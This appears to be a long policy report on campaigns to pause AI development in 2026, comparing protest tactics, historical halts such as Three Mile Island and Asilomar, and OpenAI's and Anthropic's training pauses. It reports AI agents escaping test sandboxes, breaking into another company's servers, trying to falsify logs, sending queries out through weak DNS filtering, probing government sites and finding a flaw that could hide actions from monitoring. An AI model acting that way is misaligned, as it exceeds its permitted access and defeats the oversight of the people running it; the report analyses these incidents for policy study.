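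Both explanations are plausible, and there are too few cases to decide between them. Weiss-Blatt's point is a serious one, because someone who believes that everyone is about to die may conclude that anything is justified. But the companies' leaders use similar language. Altman once warned that getting AI wrong could mean "lights out for all of us". If the danger is real, campaigners have to keep talking about it, but they can be careful about how they do so. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement after learning he had said that burning down AI laboratories was the proper reaction to the risk.

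Campaign groups may also prevent some violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said that peaceful organising gives people "something other than violence to do". The forum enforced its rule against talk of violence, but the rule had a limit, because once the man stopped posting, nobody there could argue with him.

### The case for disruption and the case against it

Disruption gets noticed when lawful protest does not. It may also make a group that only wants a treaty or a regulator look reasonable compared with the people chaining doors. A third argument is that going to jail shows that protesters believe AI companies may kill everyone, whereas holding up a placard for an afternoon can make it seem that they don't.

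Maxime Fournes of PauseAI rejects this reasoning. He called direct action "extremely counterproductive" and predicted that wider society would react to it like an immune system. He said it would also give AI companies "a golden opportunity" to call campaigners criminals and turn the public against them. He may well be right about the public, but companies have less need to link campaigners to violence when journalists already do so. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with Congress when the attack on Altman's home happened. When she landed, she faced questions about the attacker, with whom she had never worked, and had to divide her week between her own event and dealing with the attack.

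The argument from sincerity also justifies too much, because if the size of the danger justified whatever action looked most committed, it would justify violence. Besides being morally objectionable, violence would not solve the problem as the campaigners themselves describe it, since an attack that stopped one company would leave its rivals racing. It would also make governments less willing to negotiate with the people who want a treaty.

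### Experiments and surveys on disruptive protest

*The Activist's Dilemma*, by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020), gives the most direct evidence that disruption repels people. In six experiments, participants learned about protests whose tactics varied in how extreme they were. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump, and the extreme tactics included blocking roads and vandalism. In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when its tactics were more extreme. In five, they also supported its cause less, largely regardless of their earlier views on the issue. The researchers' explanation is that observers thought the actions immoral, felt less connected to the activists and so identified with them less.

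Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) then tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* reports two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, alongside a description of a second group that varied in whether it used radical tactics and whether it had a radical agenda. Radical tactics made the moderate group seem less extreme by comparison, and participants identified with it and supported it more. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

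Both papers measured what people thought just after reading a short description. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues studied a real campaign. They surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate group, rose from about 50 to about 53 percent. It tended to rise more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more.

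This suggests that a radical group can help moderate ones, but the survey had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests. The annual United Nations climate conference also opened that week and could have raised support for climate groups. People who follow the news closely would have noticed both the protests and the conference.

The three results are compatible because disruptive activists can become less popular while moderate groups in the same movement become more popular. For AI, the harms and benefits depend on three further questions.

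Most Americans already want slower AI development, so campaigners need to make the issue more prominent more than they need to win agreement. Giving up a little popularity to put AI on the agenda might be sensible, but only if people end up thinking about AI. After the attack on Altman's home, much of the attention went to the suspect and to what he had posted on campaigners' forums.

The effect of a disruptive protest also depends on whether people can tell the groups apart. The experiments described two distinct groups, and most British adults had had years to learn what Friends of the Earth was. PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI are all young and have similar names. In an invented example, another group's protest raises support for PauseAI by 3 points among people who know PauseAI wasn't responsible, and lowers it by 10 points among people who think it was. If *x* is the share who confuse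 the groups, the protest helps PauseAI only when 3(1 − *x*) > 10*x*, or when *x* is below about 23 percent. A higher share seems likely, because most people have barely heard of these groups.

Finally, the findings may not extend to serious violence. Ostarek and colleagues' survey measured reactions to a blocked motorway, which are a poor guide to how people react when somebody attacks a family home. The experiments included harsher tactics, but reading about an invented group is a much milder experience than seeing a real attack on the news. Even if moderates did gain some support by contrast, that would not justify the attack, and they too would face the police attention and loss of trust that followed.

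Simpson and colleagues' result about agendas casts some doubt on PauseAI US's strategy. In *PauseAI US*, its page for donors, the group expects most of its impact to come from making moderate safety measures more feasible by moving the *Overton window*, the range of policies that people treat as reasonable. PauseAI US uses lawful tactics, so this is mainly a claim about the effect of a radical demand. In the experiments, a radical demand without radical tactics did not increase support for the moderate group. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers measured support for a group, while PauseAI US hopes to change support for policies.

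### The break between PauseAI and PauseAI US

PauseAI and PauseAI US both reject violence and lawbreaking. Elmore told Goldman that she had "kicked out" Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law. The two organisations fell out over whether campaigners should condemn AI companies' workers as well as their work.

In June 2026, da Rui and Fournes had already written that their account of PauseAI did not cover PauseAI US, which had "a different leadership team and approach". Around the start of September, PauseAI's chief executive emailed supporters to say that the organisation no longer endorsed PauseAI US's leadership. PauseAI said it would continue to criticise harmful actions but rejected attacks on anyone's character.

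PauseAI's reasons were that personal attacks went against its commitment to nonviolence and that a movement could not win by vilifying the people it wanted to negotiate with. The second reason marked a change of emphasis. After the attacks on Altman, PauseAI had written that it avoided personal attacks because they were unethical, not because they did not serve its goals.

Elmore sees condemnation as part of telling the truth. "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them," she wrote on X. She added that there was no right way to deliver this criticism, because people resist hearing that they are doing wrong. According to one critic's summary, her broader case is that the situation is an emergency, that polite criticism is easy to ignore, that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing somebody's mind, and that public criticism brings in donations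 and volunteers.

Elmore has also called for something like the Nuremberg trials for AI company employees, including those who work on safety. The phrase divided people who otherwise agree with her about the danger. Her defenders argued that a trial is the lawful alternative to revenge, and that most people would want to prosecute anyone who built a machine that might kill everybody. Opponents objected that the Nuremberg court punished some acts that no earlier law had clearly made criminal, and executed some of the defendants. They also argued that a safety researcher who expects to stand trial if the campaign succeeds has little reason to give it evidence.

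Elmore's view follows fairly directly from the belief that the companies are endangering everyone. It is weaker as a judgement of individuals, because some employees sincerely think they are making a dangerous race safer. The weakness of PauseAI's rule is that people judge character by actions, and a campaign that asks chief executives to promise a pause has to consider whether they keep their promises. During the argument that followed the email, one participant sensibly suggested that organisations stick to facts anyone can check, such as a company's withdrawal of a safety commitment, and leave individual members to say whom they trust.

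None of the three studies tested this kind of personal criticism, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. One British supporter reported hesitating to join PauseAI UK because it seemed to share Elmore's approach. A reader of *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an appeal to raise $1 million for PauseAI US, replied that its sweeping claims about effective altruists suggested that the writer was not open to persuasion either. Others said Elmore had made it easier for them to criticise the companies openly. PauseAI had only weeks of funding left, and some observers believed that donors who disliked PauseAI US were reluctant to fund anything with the same name.

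Jacob Coxon resigned a few days after the email. His case partly supports each side. He accused his former employers in language as severe as most campaigners use, and PauseAI gained volunteers as a result. But he also had public support from Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic and were, by Elmore's standard, wrong to do so.

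## When earlier accidents slowed a technology

Accidents have sometimes led to lasting limits on a technology, but rarely by themselves. In the best-known cases, an authority already had the power to stop the work, somebody had a proposal ready, or the technology was already in commercial trouble. Political scientists have studied since the 1970s how sudden events lead to new policy, and their theories overlap with PauseAI's account of triggering events.

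### What the theories predict

A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible, harmful event that pushes a problem up the public and political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the term in the 1980s, and also applied it to symbols that catch on and to politicians' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland narrowed it to events that happen at a definite time and place. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he studied natural disasters and industrial accidents, and found that most of them changed which issues dominated debate in their field. They could also lead interest groups to mobilise, some to widen the dispute and others to contain it.

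*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) restates Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which must be rare and harmful, affect a particular place or community, and become known to officials and the public at the same moment. The Hugging Face break-in meets only part of this definition. It was rare, but it did little damage, and the public learned of it in stages over six weeks. Jacob Coxon's resignation harmed nobody, so it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. It looks more like one of Kingdon's symbols, which catch on because they express something people already vaguely sense. That would fit the polls, in which majorities had wanted slower AI development for years.

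Birkland also revised his own theory, which had assumed that events teach people about the real problem behind them. He now thinks an event may change nothing. In his view, events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but they don't create new policies on their own. He looks for effects over the two years after an event, so by his measure the Hugging Face attack can't be judged until the middle of 2028.

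Kingdon's other idea was the *policy window*, a short period in which attention to a problem, a workable solution and politicians' willingness to act all coincide. Politicians' attention can shift within days, while a serious proposal takes years to develop. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) therefore advises advocates to prepare a solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to. Most windows close before anyone can use them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016). The theory predicts that an alarming event with no acceptable proposal behind it will produce a lot of debate and little policy.

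Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises a related theory by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones about why policy stays still for so long between these moments. They attribute this to a *policy monopoly*, in which a small group controls both how people define an issue and who has a say in it. Policy changes when that control breaks down. AI companies had similar control over safety incidents because they decided what to look for and when to publish it. The Hugging Face attack weakened their control slightly because the victim spoke publicly first.

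Both theories explain how attention starts, while *Up and Down with Ecology* (Anthony Downs, 1972) also describes how it ends. In its *issue-attention cycle*, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores, until a dramatic event causes alarm and optimism that society can soon fix it. People then realise what they would have to give up for a solution. Some get discouraged, some avoid the subject and some get bored. Interest fades, and the issue settles into a "twilight realm" with occasional revivals.

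Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this course if most people do not suffer from it directly, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it does not stay exciting. AI safety meets the first two conditions, since few people have encountered a misbehaving agent and many use the companies' products every day. Under Downs's theory, the public interest of September 2026 will fade even if the danger grows.

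However, Downs also expected the agencies and programmes created at the peak to survive. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this against 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the American government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In defence, welfare, transport and two other fields, such activity was on average 66 percent higher after its peak decade than before it. Their measure shows that government remains active on a subject, not that it restrains anybody. Still, it implies that a campaign should try to secure a rule or an agency during a crisis, while the public is paying attention. Birkland points out that opponents benefit from slowing the debate, because it then moves from alarm to cost.

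### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water, and about half the core melted. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* calls it America's first major commercial nuclear accident. Little radiation escaped and nobody is known to have died from it, but well over 100,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a reactor, had opened less than two weeks before the accident.

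Protests followed quickly where organisers already existed. The Harvard Crimson reported that 2,500 people rallied on Boston Common, at an event the Clamshell Alliance, an established anti-nuclear group, had planned only two days before. A larger march in Washington on 6 May was the biggest demonstration there since the Vietnam War, according to *The Three-Mile Island Syndrome*, a broadcast report from the scene. Its sponsors, more than 200 organisations, began planning three weeks after the accident and had less than three weeks to prepare. No group campaigning for a pause in AI could organise anything similar in the summer of 2026.

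Public opinion also shifted, though not always enough to change the outcome. In Austin, Texas, a February poll had found nearly 60 percent of people in favour of the city's part in a nuclear project. When the city voted on it nine days after the accident, the opponents lost with 49 percent.

The sociologist Edward Walsh studied the towns around the plant. Researchers at the time mostly assumed that grievances are always plentiful, so protest depends on money, organisers and contacts. Walsh argued that an accident can create a grievance overnight among people who had none, which he called a *suddenly imposed grievance*. But he did not think the grievance was enough. *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985) quotes him as saying that groups form more easily when "an organized protest ideology is already available". *Differential Paths to Political Activism* (Cable, Walsh and Warland, 1988) used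 surveys, newsletters and fieldwork to compare activists from four local organisations that arose after the accident, and found two separate paths into protest.

Walsh's work helps explain why the Hugging Face attack recruited so few people. The attack suddenly imposed a grievance, but on a technology company with its own security staff, whereas residents of Harrisburg had to decide whether to evacuate their children. Walsh and Rex Warland found that even there, many people who agreed with the activists left the work to others.

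The local group Three Mile Island Alert was founded in 1977, two years before the accident, according to its *Press Packet*. It took part in the regulator's hearings and fought to keep Unit 1, the undamaged reactor next door, from restarting. The goal suited a campaign because it concerned a single reactor and success would be easy to judge, and the group won a referendum on it by a landslide. Unit 1 still restarted in 1985, six years after the accident, and the campaign caused at most part of that delay. According to Physics Today, the reactor went on to supply more than 800,000 homes and closed in September 2019.

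The protests lasted longer than Downs's theory might suggest. On the first anniversary, more than 2,000 people gathered in Boston, The Harvard Crimson reported, and almost 100 similar events took place around the country. The Boston crowd was slightly smaller than the first one, although organizers had much more time to plan.

Nationally, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. It then required better operator training, better control rooms and evacuation plans for the area around each plant. Most existing reactors kept running. In November 1979, the House of Representatives voted down a proposal to go further and halt new construction permits for six months.

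### Did the accident end reactor building?

American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. People often credit or blame the accident for the near end of reactor building, as well as for a year without licences, but Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...*, reviewed the record of every American reactor and found that the dates do not fit that explanation. Utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40 percent of all cancellations came before 1979, a figure that Hultman and Koomey (2013) repeat for the period from 1960 to 2010.

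The remaining 60 percent came afterwards, so the accident could have caused at most that share. Slower growth in demand for electricity was probably the most important other cause. Utilities had planned for demand to grow by about 7 percent a year, but growth fell to about 3 percent after the oil crisis of 1973. After ten years at that rate, demand would be about a third below a utility's forecast. Utilities normally aim to keep 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at the busiest hour, but between 1975 and 1984 they had at least 30 percent more.

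Borrowing also became expensive, with interest rates near 20 percent around 1980, and a 1978 law allowed competition from independent power companies. Reactor costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new safety rules delayed some half-built plants and made them more expensive, and that the accident damaged the industry's credibility. But they conclude that the other causes together had a greater effect on new orders.

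Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet, and estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. They start from an official goal of 1,000 plants by 2000. But utilities had given up on building nearly that many before the accident, so the estimate is better read as the number of deaths due to the loss of nuclear power for all reasons combined. Still, restraint can kill people too, and its victims are harder to identify than those of an accident.

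Some AI campaigners have drawn lessons from Three Mile Island. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* observes that a frightened public successfully demanded more regulation, and recommends shaping the media before an AI accident, perhaps with realistic fiction about AI. The paper is right about regulation, but the evidence is weakest for the idea that the accident stopped the building of reactors. Anyone who expects an AI accident to stop the building of frontier models is relying on that idea. The nuclear industry was already losing customers, and the accident, in Birkland's terms, sped up an existing trend.

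### A halt without an accident

In 1974, before anything had gone wrong, biologists stopped some of their own research on *recombinant DNA*, which is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. The year before, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had shown a practical way to put such material into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Some of their colleagues worried that a common gut bacterium carrying, for instance, genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread among people.

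In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter in *Science*. Its eleven signatories, including Cohen and Boyer, asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting.

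That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with about 150 participants. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 NIH turned these principles into rules for the research it paid for. It began to relax them within about three years, as the feared harms did not appear.

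The voluntary halt that Berg's committee requested lasted seven months, and scientists appear to have respected it although nobody could punish them for breaking it. Compliance was easier because few laboratories had the skills, no company yet sold anything made this way, the people who asked for the halt would otherwise have done the experiments themselves, and the scientists knew when they would next discuss it. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 resemble Berg's committee in their expertise, but they asked a government to prepare for a slowdown and kept working in the meantime.

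Critics complained that the Asilomar organisers kept to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The narrow agenda made agreement possible but left scientists in charge of the subject. Some outsiders did get a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where in the summer of 1976 the city council stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a panel of ordinary residents to study them. After hearing from experts for months, the panel recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed. Pull The Plug's proposed citizens' assemblies would work in much the same way and could reach a similar conclusion.

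### The pause on gain-of-function research

*Gain-of-function research* gives a virus new abilities, usually to find out which mutations would make it more dangerous. In 2011 two teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but they didn't resume it for a year.

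Accidents in government laboratories reopened the dispute over gain-of-function research in the summer of 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public health agency, admitted that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Other officials found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, and none of the accidents happened during such research. But they weakened the assurance that government laboratories do not make elementary mistakes.

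Opponents of the research were ready. In July 2014 the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until their risks and benefits had been assessed. The White House took a similar step on 17 October. It suspended new federal funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to catch through the air, and asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. NIH halted about 20 projects and later exempted around half of them.

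The government replaced the pause with case-by-case review of risky proposals on 19 December 2017, after three years and two months. The pause had never applied to private money or to foreign laboratories without American funds. The argument returned with the Covid-19 pandemic, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous research of this kind. That fits Downs's last stage, in which an old issue revives from time to time.

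Of the three cases, this one follows Kingdon's theory most closely. The accidents drew attention, the scientists offered a proposal, and the White House could carry it out without a new law.

| | Three Mile Island | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | The nuclear regulator; utilities had already stopped ordering reactors | Molecular biologists | Researchers with American federal grants |
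| What stopped | New operating licences | Two kinds of experiment | Work likely to make three types of virus more dangerous |
| For how long | About a year | Seven months, then rules | Three years and two months |
| Who enforced it | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nobody at first; NIH from 1976, through its grants | The government, through its grants |
| Was a proposal ready? | Groups were ready, but Congress rejected a wider halt | Yes, from the scientists who called for the halt | Yes, from a group of scientists |

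### Conditions that might apply to AI

Three cases are too few to give odds, and people remember these three because some restraint followed. A fair test would also include the many accidents after which nothing changed. With that caution, the cases and the theories point to five conditions that make a halt more likely to happen and to last:

1. Some authority controls a thing the work cannot do without, such as a licence or a grant.
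2. A specific proposal exists before the event, and the people in power can accept it.
3. The halt covers an activity that everyone involved can recognise.
4. Stopping costs the people who must stop fairly little.
5. A rule or an agency remains in place after the public loses interest.

AI does poorly on the first condition. Advanced chips are a possible point of control, but in the summer of 2026 no American agency licensed training runs, so the government had no license to withhold on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility. It would have needed a new law to gain that power, and passing one takes longer than most political opportunities last.

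Campaigners do better on the second condition. MIRI's draft treaty is far more detailed than anything the Cambridge Working Group had in 2014. But Cairney's condition requires a proposal that would both work and be tolerable to enough insiders, and MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for theirs is missing. If the theory is right, a window in 2026 or 2027 would favour milder proposals, such as outside evaluators or compulsory incident reports.

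The third condition also favours narrower demands. The 2014 pause applied to three specific types of virus, but a pause on frontier training needs a threshold, and PauseAI has already had to change its own. The nearest equivalent to the earlier halts would be a ban on testing models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards until the tests meet a standard of isolation. Such a ban would have stopped the July attack, but it would satisfy few of the people who want a pause because it would not slow frontier development much.

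All three halts also ended when the authorities let work resume under new rules or case-by-case review, without anybody first proving that it was safe. PauseAI wants its halt to last until people know how to build safe AI, and none of these cases shows that a government would keep a halt in place until then.

### Where the comparison is weak

The largest difference between AI and these earlier technologies is money. Nobody was selling recombinant DNA products in 1974, and Boyer did not co-found Genentech, which pioneered the business, until 1976. Gain-of-function researchers got papers and grants from their work. The nuclear industry was rich, but its customers saved money by cancelling orders. In 2026 demand for AI was growing quickly and a large part of the stock market depended on it, so the fourth condition is far from met. Whoever orders a halt will face far stronger resistance than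 NIH did.

International rivalry was also milder in the earlier cases. A biologist who ignored Berg's letter might have published first, but would have annoyed colleagues whose good opinion mattered. France kept building reactors after 1979, but that did not make American reactors work any worse. AI companies and governments believe that a rival's lead could be permanent or even dangerous. Whether or not they are right, that belief makes a voluntary halt like the one in 1974 much harder to achieve.

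In earlier cases, a few worried experts and officials could stop the work even without visible victims. Nobody is known to have died at Three Mile Island or fallen ill in the accidents of 2014, and Asilomar had no accident at all. Visible victims matter more to a mass movement because, as Birkland notes, the news media give prominence to events with vivid pictures and sympathetic victims. The Hugging Face attack left server logs instead. This is a bigger problem for PauseAI, whose plan relies on voters, than for anybody trying to persuade a regulator.

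AI campaigners have a stronger case than Berg's committee had in one respect, because they can point to an actual incident. In July 2026, AI agents escaped their test, broke into another company's servers and tried to falsify the logs. The biologists in 1974 feared something that had not happened then and, as far as anyone knows, never did.

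## What companies and governments did, and why

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed parts of their work on frontier models at least five times, although no American law required them to. Most of the stops lasted days or weeks. Each of OpenAI's followed a fault that the company had found in its own systems or models. Anthropic's reasons for delaying its next model are less clear, and there is no clear case of protest or a government making either company slow down.

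The stops affected different stages of model development. A company first *pretrains* a model on an enormous amount of text and other data, then improves it by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for good results on tasks. Models often use tools during reinforcement learning, so they have more opportunity to break out of the environment they are trained in than they do during pretraining.

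| Date | What stopped | Reason the company gave | Length | Did work resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From July, announced 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run | Yes; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
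| Announced 31 August | Anthropic's external cybersecurity tests and its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Better alignment and security | Several weeks for the training environments | Apparently yes for the training environments |
| 20 September | OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A model in training had reached the internet | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
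| 28 September | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' concerns about safety | Open-ended | Apparently not by 30 November |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI's first pause was partial. OpenAI wrote that immediately after the Hugging Face break-in it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs where they could execute code, and that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. By the time OpenAI announced the suspension, smaller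 training runs were going ahead and only the largest were still on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* says the largest run restarted on 28 August.

The second pause followed a smaller incident, described in Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). On 20 September a model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, to send a question to an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown that staff were counting on did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours. In July OpenAI had taken about a week to notice a far larger breach,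 so its monitoring had improved more than its ability to stop a run.

OpenAI's pause apparently began before the public heard that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, though readers of early reports could easily conclude that embarrassment over those incidents had caused it. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) put the decision just hours after OpenAI disclosed the behavior on 25 September. In one case, agents had found developer keys for a Department of Education service. In another, they had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. A month later, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted OpenAI's own count of 11 days up to 1 October, which puts the start at about 20 September,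 the day of the chatbot incident. OpenAI may have widened the pause later that week.

During the 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, with code and hints from its researchers. Some escaped their sealed environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across tasks that were meant to be separate. One of the flaws involved was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

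OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that containment is more important for models in development because they may not have finished their safety training. OpenAI now trains them on stored copies of web pages, though the training computers still have some outside connections.

OpenAI itself decided that these repairs were good enough, though it concedes that future models may find other gaps. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked this.

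Less is public about GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the release on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour. A company that shelves a release loses sales but can still run the model internally, as OpenAI did with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

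### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's August measures were closely related to its own break-ins, which had happened in cybersecurity tests that an outside firm helped run. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external tests of this kind and paused some reinforcement learning environments.

The November delay was more unusual because nothing had gone wrong. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei put off pretraining from November to January so Anthropic could improve its security and the model's alignment. The main security concern was theft of the model's *weights*, the numerical settings that make up a trained model. He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

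A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) objected that the headline understated the announcement, since Anthropic was also moving many researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that more than 100 people had already moved, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that dozens had moved and that more than 100 would follow, including leaders of the capability teams. Both reported that the company had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. According to Diario TI, Amodei called the measures experiments and did not promise to keep them.

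Anthropic also halted general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, Freedom Bunker reported. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, so its products were up to date when the halt began. How much the halt hurts its business depends on how long it lasts.

### How much slower did development become?

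OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, a little under a fifth of the time between its admission on 21 July and Amodei's second essay. That is a significant interruption to reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that the company slowed down overall, because neither pause clearly covered pretraining and staff could use the time to plan later experiments.

Amodei called his own six weeks "very substantial", because the gap between leading American companies seldom exceeds a few months, and their lead over Chinese companies is usually a year at most and sometimes only six months. He is right by that measure, since six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival and an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one. But a lead measures only one company's position. If its rivals kept going, Anthropic could lose its whole lead without the frontier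 slowing.

The loss is better measured against Anthropic's own speed. A few weeks before the announcement, METR had reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. If the company lost six full weeks of work in a year, it would still achieve in the remaining 46 weeks what took 92 weeks at the old rate. That would make it 77 percent faster than the year before, instead of 100 percent. The actual loss is probably smaller, because only pretraining has to wait.

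Freedom Bunker reported that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". So at least one frontier company was speeding up its releases while two others were pausing parts of their work.

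Executives' warnings are an even poorer guide to what their companies do. Common Dreams reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned after the midterm elections that people could lose control of self-improving AI and that the whole industry would have to act differently. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with much of this but pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that a government should make it do so.

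### Security faults as the cause

Evidence besides the timing suggests that security problems caused OpenAI's pauses. The company stopped the kinds of work in which its models had broken out, and restarted that work after making repairs. A pause meant only to calm the public could have been simpler and much more visible, but OpenAI did not announce the first one until it had largely ended. Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which weakens it.

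Besides the break-in, OpenAI had another reason for the first pause, which lasted two weeks. It had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because of both the break-in and this evidence. OpenAI would probably have strengthened its controls for a model like Astra even without the break-in.

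The incidents did matter, but mostly because companies responded to them directly. In PauseAI's theory, a crisis alarms voters, who press politicians to restrain the companies. In July and again in September, OpenAI's staff found that their systems leaked and stopped some of the work on them until they had made repairs, without needing pressure from voters. Such pauses tend to end when the leak is fixed, whatever the public thinks about the speed of AI.

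A break-in by itself was not enough to make a company visibly slow down. According to KTVU, Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. In one case the model guessed passwords, and in the other two it found them in a public repository. Google disclosed this only after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, and it began releasing Gemini 4 models about a month later. It may have tightened its security without saying so. OpenAI's breach was also much larger and involved agents hiding what they did, which could explain why the two companies responded differently.

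Anthropic's November delay fits the security explanation less well. Amodei said the company was acting in advance, with no incident or even a credible suspicion of one. This might be true, since by 10 June, before the summer's events, he was already writing that AI's risks had become "undeniable", citing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview rather than a break-in. But if no incident forced the delay, other pressures may have had more to do with it.

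### Staff pressure

The best evidence that employees changed a decision is OpenAI's shelving of the GPT-6.1 Astra release, which KTVU attributes directly to concerns voiced by the company's researchers. But the researchers may simply have been doing their jobs, which is different from signing letters or threatening to resign. A company that tests its models expects someone to object when one does badly.

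Employees also have influence because they are hard to replace. Amodei writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the July letter could have worried executives who need to keep hard-to-replace staff. But the letter asked for government help with a future slowdown, not for a pause at any one company. The order of events is consistent with staff having pressed Amodei to delay, and equally consistent with his having agreed with them all along.

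### Expected regulation and the stock market

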